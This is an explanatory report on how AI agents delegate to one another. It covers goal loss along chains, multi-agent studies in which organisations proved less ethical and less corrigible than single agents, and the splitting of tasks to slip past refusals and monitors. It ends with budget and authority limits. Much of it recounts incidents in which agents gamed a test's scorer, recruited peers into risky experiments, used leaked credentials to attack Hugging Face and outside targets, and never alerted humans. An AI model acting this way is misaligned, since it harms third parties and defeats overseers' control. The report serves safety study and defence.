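| Weckbecker and colleagues | It couldn't, as each agent had one successor | The effect weakened along the chain | First agent told to promote a number, all agents on one model |

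The strongest evidence that influence can grow over many hops comes from agents that could store what they received and reproduce it almost word for word. There is weaker evidence that persuasion alone can sustain a cascade. In the Twitter networks, relayed posts usually had a small effect, and in the coding team, ideas often failed at the second hop. On Moltbook, where nobody had arranged the agents' meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear spread from one convinced agent to the next.

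A cascade that stops early can still affect many agents if the first agent has a large audience. If an agent posts where 1,000 others can read it and convinces just 1% of them, it gains ten followers, even if none of the ten repeats the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker on such a network could flood it with posts and would not need an idea that spreads by itself.

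## What happens to a goal as it is passed down a chain?

Agents rewrite an ordinary task each time they pass it on, whereas a self-copying instruction spreads because it stays the same from agent to agent. As the task is rewritten, it can lose details or limits. An agent can also replace its aim with one that is easier to measure, and an orchestrator can divide it into parts that no longer show its purpose.

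### Three ways to miss a birthday

In the Lisbon example, the traveller's requirement to be home by six disappeared at the first hop, because A left it out of its message to B.

Tomašev and colleagues use the aviation term "authority gradient" to describe what happens when a senior person overestimates how much a junior colleague knows and gives an incomplete request, which the junior colleague is reluctant to question. They expect the same between AI agents, since models tend to follow instructions and to agree with whoever gives them.

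Substitution can happen even if the message leaves nothing out. The traveller asked A to keep costs down, and the cost B can see most easily is the fare. Suppose B saves €30 by choosing a flight to an airport 100 kilometres from her home, and she then pays €150 for a taxi. B has met its target, and any agent that checks only the fare will approve. B did this by mistake, but a system can also exploit the gap between a measure and what its designers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming.

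Dividing a goal causes a different problem. Suppose A asks one agent to book the flight and another to book cheap transport from the airport. The first finds a flight that lands at half past four, and the second books a shared shuttle that takes two hours. Each booking is reasonable on its own, but she gets home at half past six because "home by six" was a limit on the whole trip and each agent planned only part of it.

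### How errors add up

Suppose each hop preserves the task with probability 0.9, and errors at different hops are independent. Five hops then preserve it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Now add a check after each hop that catches 80% of faults, and suppose that the agents correct every fault it catches. A hop succeeds if the agent gets it right, or if the agent gets it wrong and the check catches the fault:

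0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

Over five hops, the probability rises to 0.98⁵, or about 0.90.

| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Check that catches 80% of faults | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The check is only this effective if it compares messages with the traveller's original request, which B and C never received. If it compared B's message to C with A's message to B, it would find nothing wrong, because A's message had already left out the arrival time. On the other hand, the calculation treats every uncaught fault as final, while real agents sometimes recover, for example by sending a question back up the chain.

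### Agents with the same blind spots

It is doubtful that hops fail independently, because the agents in a chain often run on the same model and can misunderstand the same things. Without independence, a chain of five hops that each succeed 90% of the time could preserve anywhere from 50% to 90% of tasks. In the worst case, each hop ruins a different tenth of the tasks, leaving 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In the best case, all five hops fail on the same tenth, leaving 0.9. Copies of one model are probably closer to the best case, so a chain without checks may be more reliable than the product of its hops' success rates.

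Shared blind spots weaken checks, because a reviewer tends to miss the faults it would have made itself. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, and scored both agents by fixed rules. When both were instances of Mistral Small 24B, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If each had failed independently on a tenth of the missions, the figure would have been about 5%.

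Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, so sharing a model must account for part of it. Choosing a model from a different company made no further significant difference. Some of the overlap could also come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes.

The experiment didn't measure how many faults a reviewer catches. But if the check in the earlier example caught only 10% of them, the task would survive five hops intact with probability 0.62, only slightly better than with no check.

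A developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring which agents succeed and fail together. When Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for a four-stage system, the success rate they could guarantee rose from 25% to 41% as they added more joint measurements. If a developer knows only each agent's average success rate, the guaranteed rate can be zero, as it is for five hops that each succeed 80% of the time.

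### What the failure studies measured

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 ways they fail. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Agents that were supposed to verify the results often checked something easier, such as whether a program compiled instead of whether it did what the user wanted. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the rates are out of date. The rates also don't show how much delegation contributed to the failures, since a single agent would have failed at some of the same tasks.

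In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared multi-agent systems with a single agent, giving both the same tools and computing budget. They tested four multi-agent designs on six sets of tasks, with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their best-known result, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator that checked their work limited this to 4.4 times.

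Those figures don't mean that the systems failed 17 or 4 times as often. They estimate how much extra computation came from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues also calculated a simpler ratio,

error amplification = share of tasks the group fails / share of tasks a single agent fails,

and found it to be only about 1.1 to 1.3.

How an orchestrator with subagents compares with a single agent depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, the orchestrator and its subagents succeeded on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 35%. In a planning test set in the game Minecraft, they succeeded on 28% and the single agent on 57%. To build a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator sent one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third was needed.

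A central check did not always help either. Compared with a single agent on command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better and agents under an orchestrator did 19% worse.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the downside of delegation to the detail that agents lose when they compress their context into messages. But their experiment didn't test how a goal changes over many handoffs. In the independent design, the agents never communicated, and the software joined their answers.

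*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer classification that follows agents through several rounds of discussion and allows each failure to have several causes. It is meant to help developers notice a failing run early. But it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same misunderstandings occur in runs that succeed.

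### When a group behaves worse than its members

A safety property composes if a group of agents has it whenever each agent in the group does. Anderson argues that many safety properties don't compose. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest experimental evidence in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running the same model.

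Ten of the 12 jobs were for a simulated consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another to produce a proposal for a client. The researchers based these jobs on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had achieved through discriminatory lending. In the other two jobs, a software team had to write programs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Misinformation attracted more views and treatment cost money, so the most profitable program was not the most ethical one.

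With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics score for the consultancy measured how well a proposal fitted Claude's constitution, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher. They also refused more jobs, which counted as ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals. Human annotators who rated 74 of the proposals also found the organisations' work less ethical.

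In the transcripts, when managers divided the work, subagents tended to ignore any constraint that the manager hadn't written into their part. Consultants with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow one, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. On the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most software teams used a language model with no explicit safeguards.

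Agents that did object had little effect. Colleagues ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them and carried on with the agents willing to help. This makes a group less likely to refuse than its individual members. If five agents each refuse half the time, independently, at least one is willing in 97% of cases (1 − 0.5⁵). Copies of one model would agree with each other more often than independent agents, but whenever they disagree, at least one is willing and the work can go ahead.

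Reviewers didn't solve the problem. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict between the two. Shen and colleagues also tried adding simple reviews, but these did not close the gap.

The organisations scored lower on ethics than single agents, but a newer model closed most of the gap on some jobs. The table shows the size of the gap, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

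| Job | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a group, but the gap between the two stayed the same. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, partly because it scored low even as a single agent. The effect therefore isn't a general law of organisations, and today's models could show more or less of it. But the news task shows that a company can improve a model's behaviour without reducing how much that behaviour worsens under delegation.

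### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they have to take each other into account.

They start with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It doesn't know whether the action would be good or bad. The person knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent prefers to wait if

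|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An uncertain agent waits because the person can stop a harmful action, but a confident agent sees more risk in the person's mistakes than in its own. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The table shows the firm's expected profit, first according to agent 1 and then according to agent 2.

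| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait for the manager's approval (0.49 against 0.48), and vice versa, so each agent is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Neither can then gain by changing only its own choice, so both campaigns run without approval, even though both agents estimate that they would have done better if both had waited.

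If an agent waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Each agent can rule that out by launching its own campaign, so it has a reason to escape control even though escaping is not a goal in itself.

The margins in the table are tiny because 0.48 is so close to the limit of 0.5, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Under the paper's general rule, neither agent gains by backing out of a joint launch as long as each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount. An agent acting alone would wait even if its estimates were well above 0.3. For some of these estimates, both agents waiting is also stable.

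Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of corrigible agents stay corrigible together if the value of their combined actions is the sum of each action's separate value. When an orchestrator divides a task, the values of the parts often don't add up this way. A hotel room in Lisbon is worth little without a flight there, and when two agents share a budget, what one spends limits what the other can buy.

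The result shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how language models behave. It covers two agents that choose at the same moment, can't communicate and don't learn from each other. In a delegation chain, agents act in turn and exchange messages, so one could tell the other that it will wait, though this would help only if the other believed it. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems each gain 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately. Both outcomes are stable, so each system may act immediately just because it expects the other to.

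### Dividing a task to hide its purpose

The hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split up its 2025 espionage campaign to hide it, whereas nobody in the simulated consultancy divided the work to hide anything. According to Anderson, splitting up the campaign got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

For example, a burglar could trick the Lisbon traveller's assistant into asking three subagents one question each: when her flight home lands, what her address is, and whether anyone else will be at the house on Wednesday night. A travel assistant might need any of these facts, so a subagent that answers only one question has no reason to refuse. Together, the answers show when the house will be empty.

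Training each subagent to refuse harmful requests does little against this, because no subagent receives a harmful request. The agent that divides the task is better placed to refuse because it sees more of the plan, but an attacker can divide the task by hand or use a less careful model for that step. A 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that attackers can misuse a combination of models that are each safe on their own.

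Watching each agent separately has the same weakness. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that examine one agent's actions at a time fail against divided tasks. A monitor could do better by examining related tasks together, but it would first have to recognise that they are related, which is difficult if the attacker spreads them over several accounts or companies.

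Another defence is to block every request in a dangerous field, whatever its apparent purpose. Anderson says the filters on Claude Fable are meant to do this in the highest-risk fields. Dividing a task is less useful against such a filter, because each piece may still be recognisably part of the field. But the filter also blocks legitimate work, so a company can't use it everywhere. Attackers can still divide tasks in the fields it leaves open. Models with freely downloadable weights are more exposed, because they rely on their own refusals.

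## How did about 1,200 OpenAI agents come to direct one another in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Nobody had put any of them in charge, but some began to hand out work. Others accepted it and passed parts of it on, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most public information about how they organised comes from two accounts published on August 26, one by OpenAI and one by Wijk and colleagues, researchers from METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at the company.

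### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

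OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, starting on July 7. Each had a computation budget, and some could run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Only a small minority of the agents joined the others. According to OpenAI, the chance of joining tended to rise with how hard the task was and how much reasoning an agent could do. The group was therefore mostly made up of agents that were stuck and had time to keep trying, which makes it a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would join such a group.

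### A shared place to write

The agents could install software from Artifactory, which gave them a way to leave messages. The practice began during a training run on May 12, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI wiped this first message board in early July, as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory after an outage.

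Agents were leaving messages again less than a day after the tests resumed. Late on July 8, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task started the board that most of the others would use. It had already discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents used the same system. When it concluded that its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw the name in the list of folders and replied by creating more folders. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

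Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's contents for July 7 to 13, mostly by the words that messages began with.

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Coordination makes up about 5% of the total, but this probably understates how much agents directed one another. One assignment the investigators reproduce begins with the agents' code for a reply, so under their method it would count as information rather than coordination.

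### From asking for help to assigning work

On the first evening, agents mostly asked questions. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. However, some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. From then on, agents with very different tasks shared the problem of how to fool this scorer.

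The scorer the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Everything they organised over the following days was based on this mistaken belief, which none of them could easily check.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes because it thought the new agent could take over the research. The new agent decided that too many agents were duplicating work and that it should delegate. By about one o'clock that afternoon it had sent 31 assignments, and it eventually sent hundreds.

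Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share started at around 20% on July 9 and fell to around 5% by July 11, as its activity declined and other large coordinators appeared. These figures are rough because they compare numbers from two ways of recognising an assignment.

Agents that accepted the successor's assignments often delegated parts of them, which extended its influence beyond its own messages. Its work reached nine of the 30 randomly sampled agents this way, counting all those that received an assignment, whether or not they carried it out. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

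The limits in commercial tools would not have applied here, because the successor had not created any of the agents it directed. It could not force them to obey, but it had a long budget, its predecessor's notes and an overview of who was doing what.

### A chain on the message board

The best-documented chain began with agent 49903. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could observe how the scorer worked. Agent 49903 proposed that agents leave behind a small program that would report to the board once scoring began. A malfunction in the program could cause the agent that left it to fail its own task, and the report would come too late to help that agent.

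Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on July 9, with limited success. Agent 49903 planned a more ambitious attempt but decided the risk to its own task was too high and deleted its program minutes before submitting.

The successor read the early reports and put a series of agents in charge of continuing the work and finding volunteers. Several attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, a volunteer called URI23816B tried again with files and advice from many other agents, and its program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

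The idea passed from 49903 to the successor, then to the agents that the successor put in charge, and then to the volunteer, who took a risk that 49903 had refused to take. In an ordinary system, the orchestrator keeps a record of the agents it has launched. No agent on the board could see this whole chain, and the investigators had to reconstruct it from transcripts.

### Recruiters and volunteers

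The successor often assigned recruiting to an agent with plenty of time left. The recruiter looked for agents whose budgets were almost used up and tried to persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances. This division of work made sense for the group because recruiting took time and an agent about to stop had less to lose.

Recruiters also looked for agents that were "poisoned", the board's word for an agent that had seen its calculated flag. The agents believed the scorer would find the flag in such an agent's transcript and disqualify the agent. Recruiters argued that a poisoned agent therefore had nothing left to lose.

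One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told KAM1196A that it would lose no score because it was already poisoned, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A hesitated over giving up its remaining budget, but reasoned that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

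Another agent agreed to a similar request even though it had a very large budget left. It first objected that agreeing would forfeit its own chance, then concluded that its chance was probably close to zero.

Some volunteers did lose everything they had left. On July 9, an agent called 53927 agreed to test whether it could make its virtual machine reset. Its transcript ends just after it announced the experiment, and it never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. After that, the agents were more careful about forcing resets, but volunteers kept taking part in other risky experiments.

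The recruiters persuaded the volunteers, and there is no sign that they lied. They seem to have believed in the scorer as firmly as the volunteers did. But their central argument was false, because a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting its flag. A rule against deception would not have protected the volunteers from a recruiter who was sincerely mistaken.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

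Hundreds of agents shared files and machines, so they adopted a few conventions to avoid disrupting one another. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a piece of work. Agents used HOLD to ask others to stop, VETO to block a proposal, and GO to clear an action.

The agents also copied useful inventions. When the list of messages became too long to read comfortably, one agent created a folder as its personal inbox and asked others to write to it there. Another agent had tried this hours earlier and received nothing, but this time other agents adopted the idea. About eight hours later, one agent copied the design from a third agent's inbox, and the copy eventually held 124 entries.

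The conventions could work well. In one team, a file that belonged to agent B disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only B was allowed to write there. D looked at how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. B later returned, thanked D and resumed its role.

Another agent used the same procedure for a riskier plan. It said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed the plan, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. Agents see new messages only when they check the board, so 40 seconds of silence revealed almost nothing about whether the others agreed.

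Nothing enforced the rules either. One agent found its files overwritten despite its HOLD. Another complained that a peer's programs were blocking its work and that the peer had ignored requests to pause. A HOLD worked when other agents chose to respect it. Many did during the attack on Hugging Face, waiting while a leading agent prepared its next step.

Some agents began to treat these conventions as permission. After obtaining credentials for a cloud computing service, one agent noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. The rules had developed to stop agents from getting in each other's way, so following them did not show that OpenAI or the credentials' owner allowed the action.

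### Signed messages

Anyone could post under any name. Early on July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action. An agent called CDA23 then announced that future GO messages would need a digital signature.

To sign messages, an agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and posts the public one on the board. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

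By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking it, which removed the signature's protection.

A valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had posted the key, not that this agent had any right to give orders. The scheme addressed impersonation among the agents, but OpenAI had not authorized any signer to direct the others.

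### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the effort to fool the scorer. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, but access required the owner's approval. It asked the board whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, agent 38148c found working credentials on the public internet and posted them. The investigators infer from one line of its reasoning that it was probably acting on an assignment from another agent, MARB051.

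Early on July 11, 38148c found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers. MARB051 abandoned its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for organising the work. The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 became able to run commands on the servers. It became one of several coordinators that assigned other agents to different "lanes" of the attack. The successor, which had organised much of the earlier work, played only a minor part. It sent some assignments in the hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection.

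At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know why. All 11 agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

The organisation partly survived the loss of its leaders. New coordinators, including CDA23, were active on July 13, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. The messages outlasted the agents that wrote them, so newcomers could learn the group's methods by reading them.

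### Why did the agents join?

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on the morning of July 11. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason that the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
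| Seeing what it could find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| A chance to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they read about a promising discovery on a board that hundreds of others were reading, not because another agent had ordered them to. Delegation then helped divide the work among agents that were already willing.

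Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was not within the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

In another case, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but paused after reminding itself that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent reacted with "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

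OpenAI presents this as an example of how a peer could manipulate an agent. The excerpts also fit a less dramatic explanation: the agent was both waiting for its turn and worrying about harm, and GO told it only that its turn had come. Either way, the agent called the message an authorisation, although the sender had no authority to approve an attack on another company. The published excerpts can't show whether GO or the short deadline mattered more.

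### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither account includes a count of the agents that left, so it is unclear how common refusal was.

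Agents could also spread ethical objections through the group's own rules. One agent considered using an account it had reached through a hacked system to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, whose discoveries had made the attack possible, vetoed the email, and the first agent dropped the idea.

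No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. According to the AI analysis, these agents thought that reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, with the same group that was causing the problem.

### Collective purpose, reward-seeking or imitation?

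The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and some of their behaviour fits those words. They shared discoveries freely and rarely made explicit trades. The investigators did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the group without contributing. Some agents set up reporting programs for the scorer while acknowledging that only others could benefit.

Self-interest could also explain much of this. The agents all believed that the same scorer was grading them, so a general way to fool it would have helped nearly all of them. Working for the group usually required the same actions as working for oneself.

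The cases where an agent's own interests conflicted with the group's are informative but mixed. Volunteers gave up their chances for others, but several did so only after deciding that they had little chance left. Agent 49903 withdrew when it judged that its experiment could keep it from passing. This looks more like a willingness to help when they thought they had little to lose than like loyalty to a common cause.

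Imitation could explain how quickly the attack grew, and some agents cited their peers as a reason to continue. But the surge followed a technical breakthrough that would have interested each agent even if no other had joined. Most of the agents also ran on the same model and had similar problems, so they could have made the same decision independently, which Anderson calls a correlated failure.

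The evidence best fits the explanation that the agents were mainly trying to pass their tests, and that their peers gave them both the means and an excuse. Anderson adds that the swarm could instead be treated as a single agent that was less aligned than its members. That description accounts for how the group could do things no member had planned, but it fits less well with the ignored HOLDs and the agents that overwrote each other's files.

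Anderson also expects rogue swarms to develop more ambitious goals over time, because an agent with a larger goal has more reason to recruit help. This group's behavior only partly supports that prediction. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected credentials or access that might be useful to the group in general, but the group's overall aim was still to get past a test.

An experiment could separate these explanations. In a sealed environment with a simulated company to attack, researchers could give new agents the same impossible tasks and one of three versions of the board. The first would contain only the technical discovery, the second would add that hundreds of peers had joined, and the third would also add a personal assignment. If imitation mattered, more agents should join with the second version than with the first. The researchers would need a different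 model, because OpenAI has blocked access to the one that drove the incident, even for its own research staff.

### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The investigators can say with some confidence which agent wrote which message, because they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had. They estimate that their data cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. Some communication took place elsewhere, and agents remained active after July 13.

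The investigators are less certain about motives. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so they had to rely heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, and these agents often managed large trees of their own subagents. The analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

In one case, an agent in the attack had given a malicious code change an innocent-sounding description, and an analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. It counted their approval in the agent's favour, much as the agents themselves had done.

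GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

Wijk and colleagues also could not determine how much of the group's coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But during the period they studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined.

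### The Mythos 5 case

Later that month, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also coordinated without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the agents against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do.

The case was much smaller. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between July 25 and 28. The actions failed and caused no known harm. They were concentrated in 10 of the attempts, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

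The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The fake identities were meant to influence a human, whereas the recruiting agents at OpenAI pressured other agents.

The agents also seem to have coordinated more loosely. Anderson says that some instances of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The public descriptions mention no coordinator, assignments or rules like those on the OpenAI board. An agent that finds and uses another's account may not be following anyone's direction.

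OpenAI's message board began similarly, though, with notes that other agents happened to find in a shared place. The British case also shows that unsanctioned coordination is not limited to one company's models. Neither case shows how often this happens in ordinary use, because both groups of agents were attempting difficult hacking tasks with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

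## How can the authority passed down a chain be limited?

On OpenAI's message board, an agent could post a credential it had no right to use, and hundreds of other agents could pick it up. In a sanctioned chain, software can control how much authority each agent passes to the next. The basic rule, called attenuation, is that an agent may pass on no more authority than it has.

### The rule, applied to the Lisbon trip

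Suppose an agent holds a grant with a set of permissions P, an expiry time e, a remaining depth d (the number of further hops the grant allows) and a budget b. If the agent passes authority to a child agent, the child's grant has to satisfy

P′ ⊆ P,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ ≤ d − 1.

The child's permissions are then a subset of the parent's, its grant expires no later, and its remaining depth is at least one smaller. Another condition covers all the children together. If the parent spends c itself, the children's budgets must satisfy

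c + b₁′ + b₂′ + … ≤ b.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a strict version of the rule for a single child. Each grant covers one action on one resource, and the child's grant must match both exactly. The condition on the total comes from work on budgets. For example, *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) checks this condition before any agent starts work.

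The table shows how the agents might divide a grant of €300 that the traveller gives A on Monday morning.

| Agent | Permissions | Budget | Expires | Further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, her assistant | Change her flights, book airport transport | €300 | 18:00 | 3 |
| B, the booking agent | Change her return flight | €200 | 12:00 | 2 |
| A shuttle-booking agent | Book airport transport | €80 | 12:00 | 0 |
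| C, the airline's agent | Change this reservation | €150 | 10:00 | 1 |

A has €300. It gives B €200 and a second agent €80, and keeps €20 for a seat fee, so it has nothing left to give a third. B passes €150 of its €200 to C. If the change turns out to cost €160, C can't pay, but B can raise C's budget without going back to A. If it costs €210, B has to ask A for more.

C may pass the authority to one more agent, such as D at the card company, but D can't pass it on. In the earlier seven-hop chain, each company counted only its own layers. Here the grant includes the number of further hops allowed, so the chain of authority ends at D regardless of who runs the agents. This works only if every company's software checks that number, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run systems for future work.

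### Keeping to a shared budget

The condition on the total is easy to miss because each child's grant can look correct without it. A could give B and the shuttle agent €300 each. Neither would have more than A, but together they could spend €600. In the earlier tree of 155 agents, the same mistake would let them spend up to €46,500. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, has this kind of spending limit. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the limit applies to each credential separately and that other software has to track the total.

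In 50 runs of a three-agent research team, *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested whether the agents' budgets added up to more than the parent's, and they never did. In one run, however, an agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. According to Zhu and Wang, the software checks between actions, so a single call to a model can go over budget before anyone knows how many tokens it will use. A payment is easier to control because the software can check the price before the money is spent.

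Agents can overspend even a correctly divided budget when messages get lost. Suppose B sends a €200 payment to the airline and the reply never arrives. A's software waits ten minutes, assumes that B has crashed and takes the €200 back. A gives it to a second booking agent, which buys a ticket. Then B's payment goes through, and the agents have spent €400 from a budget of €300.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat money as used until there is proof that it wasn't. Their ledger always has to balance:

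available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued.

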